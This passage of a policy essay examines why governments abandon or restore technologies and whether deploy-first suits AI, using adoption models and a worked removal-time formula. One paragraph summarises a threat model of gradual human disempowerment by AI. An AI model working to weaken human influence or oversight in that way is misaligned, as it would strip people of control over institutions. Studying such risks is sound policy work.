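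Stegmaier and colleagues' main example is the European Union's phase-out of the incandescent light bulb, which started with 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and extended to weaker ones by 2012. It met little resistance, and the manufacturers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed. The researchers call the case exceptional. As with the Pentagon's change of AI supplier, companies could profit by selling the replacement. No company stood to gain in the same way when New Orleans told its detectives to do without face recognition.

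Governments often roll back a technology without an outside event forcing them to. Johnson and colleagues found that the owners of most abandoned algorithms gave them up by choice. Most of the American governments that gave up license plate readers cancelled before their contracts expired. A deadline also doesn't guarantee a rollback, since the surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired in June 2026.

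### A lasting change in the threat

Changes in threat explain part of the difference. The United States agreed to give up chemical weapons as its rivalry with the Soviet Union eased, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs when it had fewer enemies to fear. Finland returned to landmines when it felt more threatened. But the United States did not reverse course when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it destroyed its last chemical weapon the following year. By the time of the invasion, it had already destroyed more than nine-tenths of its stockpile, was bound by a treaty and had better weapons.

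Perceived threat is also hard to measure, because officials who want a technology have a reason to stress the danger it addresses. Insurance Journal says New Orleans passed its 2020 ban when crime was low, but killings were already rising across the country that year. The council may have paid more attention to crime in 2022 partly because the police and the mayor were by then campaigning for repeal.

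### Why technologies came back

New Orleans reopened its decision because of rising crime, and Finland because of war. But many places became more violent after 2020 without repealing their bans on face recognition, so rising crime cannot be enough on its own to cause a repeal. Dave also reported increased lobbying by the companies that develop the software.

Rollbacks tended to last when users no longer wanted the technology, and this pattern fits the table better than any of the five explanations. Police wanted face recognition, cameras and prediction software after losing them, and the Finnish army wanted mines. The NSA no longer wanted its phone records programme, and Britain's identity cards had almost no users to defend them. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* (2026), a handbook chapter, distinguishes technologies that weaken through uncoordinated pressures from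 those that governments deliberately dismantle. A ban can take away something people use every day, while a technology that has already lost its users has few people left to campaign for its return.

Voting machines are the exception. Dutch officials had liked them, and so presumably had many German and American officials, yet none has gone back to the old machines. Paper did the job well enough in these countries, and it gained increasing returns of its own as new rules came to depend on it. Nearly every American state now requires some form of audit after an election, so a county returning to paperless machines would have to give up a meaningful check as well as its paper ballots.

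Most bans on police technology did not develop this kind of support. The New Orleans council could repeal its ban with the same ordinary majority that had passed it, and Virginia's law provided for later authorisation from the start. The people a ban protects are also hard to organise, because nobody knows who would have been wrongly arrested without it, while detectives can point to unsolved cases.

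Pierson points out that politicians who expect to lose power sometimes write rules that even they will find hard to change. Britain went further by destroying its identity register, and Finland by destroying its mines. Later governments could still replace them, but that would take more time and money than a vote.

A technology can also stay in use after officials say they have stopped using it. In remarks Michigan Public carried in December 2025, the New Orleans police superintendent said officers would get no live face recognition alerts until the department was clearly within the law. The ACLU reported in 2026 that the programme was still running, citing emails an activist had obtained through records requests. If so, the department never rolled the technology back, and this is not a case of a rollback that was later reversed.

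### Stopping use and undoing harm

When a government stops using a technology, it prevents new harm but does not repair past harm. Randal Reid spent days in jail after a false face recognition match, and a ban on the technology does not undo that. Compensating the people Robodebt harmed will have taken about twice as long as the scheme ran.

Stegmaier and colleagues use the word "aftercare" for the work that remains after a technology ends, such as storing nuclear waste, and note that it can last longer than the technology did. Sometimes the replacement has to be phased out too. The compact fluorescent lamps that replaced incandescent bulbs contain mercury, so governments then had to plan to phase them out.

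Financial harm is the easiest to reverse, provided the government knows whom it overcharged, but most people who lost care in Arkansas got nothing. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, organisations that dropped hiring software did not reconsider the applicants it had rejected, and closed child welfare investigations stayed closed. None of the system owners they studied paid for psychological or other non-financial harm, which makes Australia's later Robodebt settlement unusual.

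Deleting data protects people from later misuse, but it can destroy the evidence they need to prove what happened to them. Governments could do as the NSA did with its old phone records, when it cut off analysts' access and promised to destroy the records once the lawsuits were over.

Knowledge is much harder to remove. *Killing the coal*, a study of ending coal power, argues that technologies almost never disappear completely. South Africa's bomb engineers and PredPol's maker kept their expertise after the withdrawals. Such expertise is sometimes useful, since it lets a country rebuild its defences when it has misjudged a neighbour.

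### What the cases cannot establish about cause

The table has only 18 cases, too few to cover the 32 possible combinations of five explanations that can each be true or false. Some cases also fit several explanations. British identity cards had few users, good fallbacks and a new government committed to ending them, and any one of these might explain the rollback. Pierson calls this the "many variables, few cases" problem and warns that it gets worse when the order of events matters, as it does in any account of entrenchment.

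The table also contains only withdrawals. Brazil's voting machines and Section 702 show that governments keep some technologies despite serious criticism, but two examples are too few to show what distinguishes the systems governments drop from those they keep. Some withdrawals have also had much longer to be reversed than others. Germany has had 17 years to bring back voting machines, while San Diego has had less than a month to bring back its plate readers.

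Another weakness of the explanation based on users' wishes is that it came from these cases, so they cannot confirm it. The 268 American governments that recently gave up plate readers could provide a fairer test, because most of them dropped the same product within two years. Researchers could record now which police chiefs agreed with the decision and which were overruled, then check in 2030 where the cameras have returned. If users' wishes matter as much as the table suggests, the cameras should return less often where the police wanted to drop them than in cities where the council overruled the police. In Bland County, Virginia, for example, the sheriff gave up the readers because they had recovered so few stolen cars.

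## Does the record support wait-and-see for AI?

The record gives some support to a wait-and-see approach to AI in government offices, where AI is deployed first and corrected later, but not to wait-and-see as a general policy. The Dutch dropped voting machines within a year of a serious warning because they still had paper ballots. Several other governments took five years or more to give up a technology, and in every case the technology was their own. Most AI is in private use, which a government can end only by making other people stop.

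### The case for deploying first

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the deploy-first principle "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default, since problems "can be addressed later" if they appear at all. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. His main example is the internet, where American rules prohibited commercial use until 1989. The officials behind those rules probably could not imagine the online shops and search engines they were holding back, and the size of the loss became clear only after the rules ended.

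Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, asked Congress to take the same "try-first" approach to AI. Congress would override state rules on the most advanced models, and states would rely on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination, once an AI product had hurt someone. States could still set rules for AI in policing, schools and elections. That exception is consistent with the argument for permissionless innovation, which is about the freedom of private inventors. A welfare office buying fraud-detection software needs nobody's permission, and the people it investigates cannot switch to another office. A defender of permissionless innovation could consistently want governments to test their own systems before using them.

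In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for patience. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people must turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

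Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that tests can find most risks in advance. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and a readiness to change course.

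A single agency can adopt a tool quickly even when the economy as a whole changes slowly. The Pentagon, for example, came to rely on Claude in little more than a year. The "normal technology" argument also does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell.

The forecast of slow change may be wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and overturn assumptions about what it cannot do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan take a middle position. They see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research and are less sure how dangerous that would be, but conclude that some preparation is justified anyway.

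Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that resilience depends on legislators and agencies working together competently, and they call the US government's efforts so far "underwhelming". Their case for patience therefore relies on repairs to ordinary policymaking that have barely begun. They still prefer those repairs to restricting what AI companies can release. They point out that American limits on encryption software held back a technology that online banking came to depend on, until courts and the executive branch lifted them.

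### The case for holding back

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Some sectors that have switched can then go back, but others cannot, and the damage to them is permanent.

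In a simplified form of the model, a sector should switch when

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*r* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*r* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now, where *Q* is the quality of the new (N) or old (O) technology. On the right, *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. In it, *δ* is the damage per unit of output, *g* is each technology's growth rate, and *r* is the rate at which people discount the future.

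Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector can switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years, with only about 3% of sectors switching in the first 20.

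If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with a very large future benefit. Faster improvement therefore justifies slower adoption if the damage would exceed the technology's output, but faster adoption if the damage would be smaller.

In the model, lock-in is permanent, but in most of the rollback cases governments got out after some years, though many of those cases were chosen because a withdrawal did happen. Temporary lock-in would justify faster adoption than these figures suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

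In this model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated falsehoods that harm democracy. Government agencies can have similar incentives, as when Australia counted the money from Robodebt's false debts as savings. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or letting low-risk sectors adopt it freely while keeping it out of the riskiest ones until a set date.

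*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that withdrawing any single AI system would not reverse. People influence governments and companies partly because those institutions need them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and voting and consumer choice become weaker checks. Any one company or state that holds back risks falling behind its competitors, and people put less effort into learning work that AI does cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be "effectively irreversible" even without a sudden AI takeover.

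This argument assumes that AI can eventually replace most human labour and that people will not act together in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. The campaigns against licence plate readers give some reason to expect resistance, since residents persuaded many councils to give up the cameras. But those councils still needed residents' votes, and none of the rollback cases involved a government that no longer depended on its citizens.

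### Whether learning requires deployment

Waiting for more information helps only if the information arrives without the technology being in use. Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans (2024) assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that use itself reveals harm. In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period rises with the share of possible uses adopted, and full adoption makes discovery certain.

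Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. A government that puts the chance of harm at 40% expects a net loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). If AI proves harmful, the government withdraws it. If not, which is 60% likely, the government gains 1 in the second period. If it values the second period at 90% of the first, that prospect is worth 0.54, so adoption has an expected net benefit of 0.34 over the two periods.

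This reasoning holds only if the government can withdraw AI immediately. If adoption is irreversible, a partial start can be best. With the same figures, a government that puts the chance of harm at 30% should start at about 60% of full adoption, although it would adopt everywhere if it could not learn. At 35%, it should start at a little under half, although it would not adopt at all if it could not learn.

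The table compares each situation with one in which the government cannot learn. An optimistic government expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms on average, and a pessimistic one expects the reverse.

| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| Laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

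Laboratory tests work best where a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many medicines do. Gans thinks these tests work less well for AI that changes people's behaviour. A chatbot might discourage pupils at first by making schoolwork harder to assess, then give them new ways to learn, and a short trial would measure only the first effect.

But governments do not always learn from using a technology, or act on what they learn. New Orleans police had not tracked their face recognition searches, and Australian officials kept Robodebt running even though they knew it produced wrong debts. In Gans's model, by contrast, a government that can withdraw a harmful technology does so as soon as it learns of the harm.

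The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on it. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, stopped about a tenth of the early internet within a day, and no agency was watching for such an event. Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons by 1946 but took decades to agree on effective treaties. A government that deploys AI first and waits to see what goes wrong has to avoid both kinds of failure.

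*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to release an AI system immediately or try it on a limited scale, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The paper finds that taxing harm is not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their expectations. A limited trial also makes a system easier to stop. Nine of the 61 entries that Redden and colleagues collected were systems that agencies had dropped after a pilot.

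### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of removal. Suppose a government can deploy a system now or test it for *D* years first. The system has a probability *p* of being harmful. It brings a yearly benefit *B* if it is harmless and does yearly net harm *H* if it is not. People need *d* years to discover the harm, and the government then needs *w* years to remove the system. Deploying now is better if

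(1 − *p*) × *B* × *D* > *p* × *H* × (*d* + *w*)

The left side is the expected benefit that a test would delay, and the right side is the expected harm that it would prevent.

Suppose the chance of harm is 30%, the yearly benefit is 1, the yearly harm is 2, the test takes three years and discovering the harm takes two. The left side is 0.7 × 1 × 3 = 2.1. The right side is 0.3 × 2 × (2 + *w*), or 0.6 × (2 + *w*). Deploying now is better only if the government can remove the system in less than 1.5 years. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

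| Change to the example | Removal must take less than |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years |
| 10% chance of harm | 11.5 years |
| 50% chance of harm | Testing is better even with instant removal |
| Yearly harm of 5 | Testing is better even with instant removal |
| One-year test | Testing is better even with instant removal |
| Discovery in six months | 3 years |
| Test catches only half of harmful systems | 5 years |

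With the original numbers, the Dutch voting machines pass, because the government withdrew them within a year of the campaigners' warning. Robodebt fails, at five years from the first legal advice. The NSA's collection of phone records also fails, at more than five years from the leak, as does paperless voting in the United States, at more than 20 years.

For some cases, only the total time in service is known. This includes both discovery and removal, so the limit is 3.5 years. Michigan's automatic fraud findings (about two years) and the Arkansas care formula (up to three) fall within it, but SyRI (about six) and PredPol (about eleven) exceed it. The Pentagon replaced Claude in seven months, well within the limit, but that measures how fast an agency carried out an order, not how long it took to respond to a harm.

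A government deciding whether to deploy first should use its average removal time, which a few slow cases can raise sharply. If it removes nine of ten harmful systems after one year and the tenth after 20 years, the average is 2.9 years, almost twice the limit. The rollback cases probably understate the average, because they leave out harmful systems that are still in use.

The formula also leaves out damage that continues after removal. Some of Robodebt's victims, for example, are still waiting for full compensation. If removal takes one year, deploying first comes out ahead by 0.3 of a year's benefit. At a 30% chance of harm, lasting damage equal to one year's benefit would cancel that advantage.

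Removal time also depends on discovery time, because staff and other systems come to rely more on a technology the longer its harm goes unnoticed. The formula also doesn't account for governments removing something useful, as some cities probably did when they switched off red-light cameras. And because it adds everyone's gains and losses together, it could favour a fraud detector that saves each taxpayer a little money but bankrupts a few hundred innocent people, even though a court could have good reason to stop it.

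### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Many AI models are easier to replace than a benefits database or a stockpile of nerve gas. The maker of a model that runs on its own computers can also withdraw it from every customer at once. Most of the remaining American contact-tracing apps ended similarly, through a decision by Apple, Google and the server operator. A government can therefore lose a hosted model it wants to keep, and may need new legal powers to shut down one it considers dangerous.

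Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can copy and run it. Nobody can recall those copies. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They conclude that restrictions gain little time, and that governments should strengthen defences such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

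But this also makes wait-and-see a poor policy for publishing weights. If a published model turns out to help people build weapons, a government can stop its own staff from using it, but criminals will still have it. In the formula, *w* would have no limit. Publication lets outside researchers study the model and makes users less dependent on a few companies. A developer has to weigh these benefits against the risks before publishing, because it cannot withdraw the model later.

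A fallback that depends on people can also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Paper ballots take little practice to use, but caseworkers who have not assessed a claim for years may lose the skill, and new recruits may never learn it. Arkansas had to train assessors after using its care formula for no more than three years. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel had worked with Claude for little more than a year, so their experience is little evidence of what an agency could still do after ten years.

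Private use makes the biggest difference. A council can vote to switch off its own cameras, but withdrawing a product from companies and households requires a law and enforcement, often against people who like the product. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. That alone would exceed the limit in the worked example. A regulator that already had the power to order a recall could act much sooner.

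### Measures that keep exit possible

Collingridge advised governments to make technologies correctable from the start. The rollback cases provide evidence on several methods for doing this, though some of these methods have not been tried.

Expiry dates in temporary laws ended several European contact-tracing apps, but by then most people had stopped needing them. The usual objection is that legislators routinely renew such laws. Congress repeatedly renewed Section 702, and the surveillance it authorized continued even after the law lapsed. Expiry dates can also end safeguards, as when California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired.

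San Diego's yearly review of surveillance technology also looked like a formality while the council kept approving its plate readers. When support collapsed in late 2026, the review gave members a ready way to end the programme. Expiry dates and scheduled reviews therefore seem to help governments drop a technology faster once they want to, but they rarely make governments want to. A stricter rule would end a system's use unless an independent evaluator found that it worked better than the older method. Legislators could still waive the rule, but they would have to do so in public.

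Exit clauses have a better record. Some Texas cities could end their Flock contracts with a month or two of notice, and most of the American governments that gave up license plate readers did so before their contracts expired. Irish election officials, by contrast, had committed to years of storage for voting machines the country never used nationwide. A supplier may charge more for a contract that a customer can leave early. An exit clause also helps little when an agency has no alternative system, which is one reason Michigan kept MiDAS for so long.

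Using several suppliers protects a government if one fails, but not if they all share the same flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on one AI model with the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could attack a huge number of computers. Gans recommends funding alternative AI designs even while one type dominates, so that regulators have a safer option if a problem emerges. Nuclear power is a warning, because military priorities shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. None of the governments in the rollback cases had funded alternatives like this. Much of the money would also go to designs that nobody ends up needing.

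The evidence is strongest for keeping a fallback in working order. A few Dutch municipalities had never stopped using paper ballots, and the rest could return to them within months. An agency using AI to assess claims could keep a similar fallback by sending a random 5% of cases to staff who work without it. This would use up some of the savings, but it would keep staff in practice, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would reveal errors. Someone outside the agency needs to see the results, because officials can ignore bad ones. Australian officials made a comparison like this before Robodebt began, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

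None of the governments appears to have rehearsed a shutdown. The closest example is the hand count that members of the Dutch election commission watched before the government withdrew its voting machines. An agency could switch off an AI system for a day and record which tasks staff could not complete. It would also need occasional longer trials to find problems that build up over weeks, such as a backlog of appeals.

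### How current policies measure up

The EU's AI Act was originally closer to a test-first approach. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, to meet safety and accuracy standards before selling it. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The earlier of the new dates is more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the act.

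A reasonable argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The amendment also weakens the fear that mistakes in early AI regulation will be permanent. The Centre for Future Generations had expected the act to be "difficult to amend", but the EU changed it within two years of its entry into force.

The delay still moves the EU towards deploying AI first, without the safeguards that would make doing so safer. The postponed duties include monitoring and record-keeping, which would help people discover harm sooner. The act as passed in 2024 also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. It gave public authorities until 2030 to comply. If the exemption's cutoff moved with the deadlines, more systems will qualify.

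The EU can move faster when the harm is obvious and few people defend the product. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply.

The US government's rule for its own civilian agencies is closer to a workable form of wait-and-see, because it requires them to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. But agencies judge their own compliance, and few withdrawals are known. The rule would be much stronger if an outside body could inspect systems and order a shutdown.

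India's planned database of AI incidents could help people discover harms sooner. But new laws on emerging risks are to come later, so the government may know that a private system is harmful well before it has specific powers to remove it.
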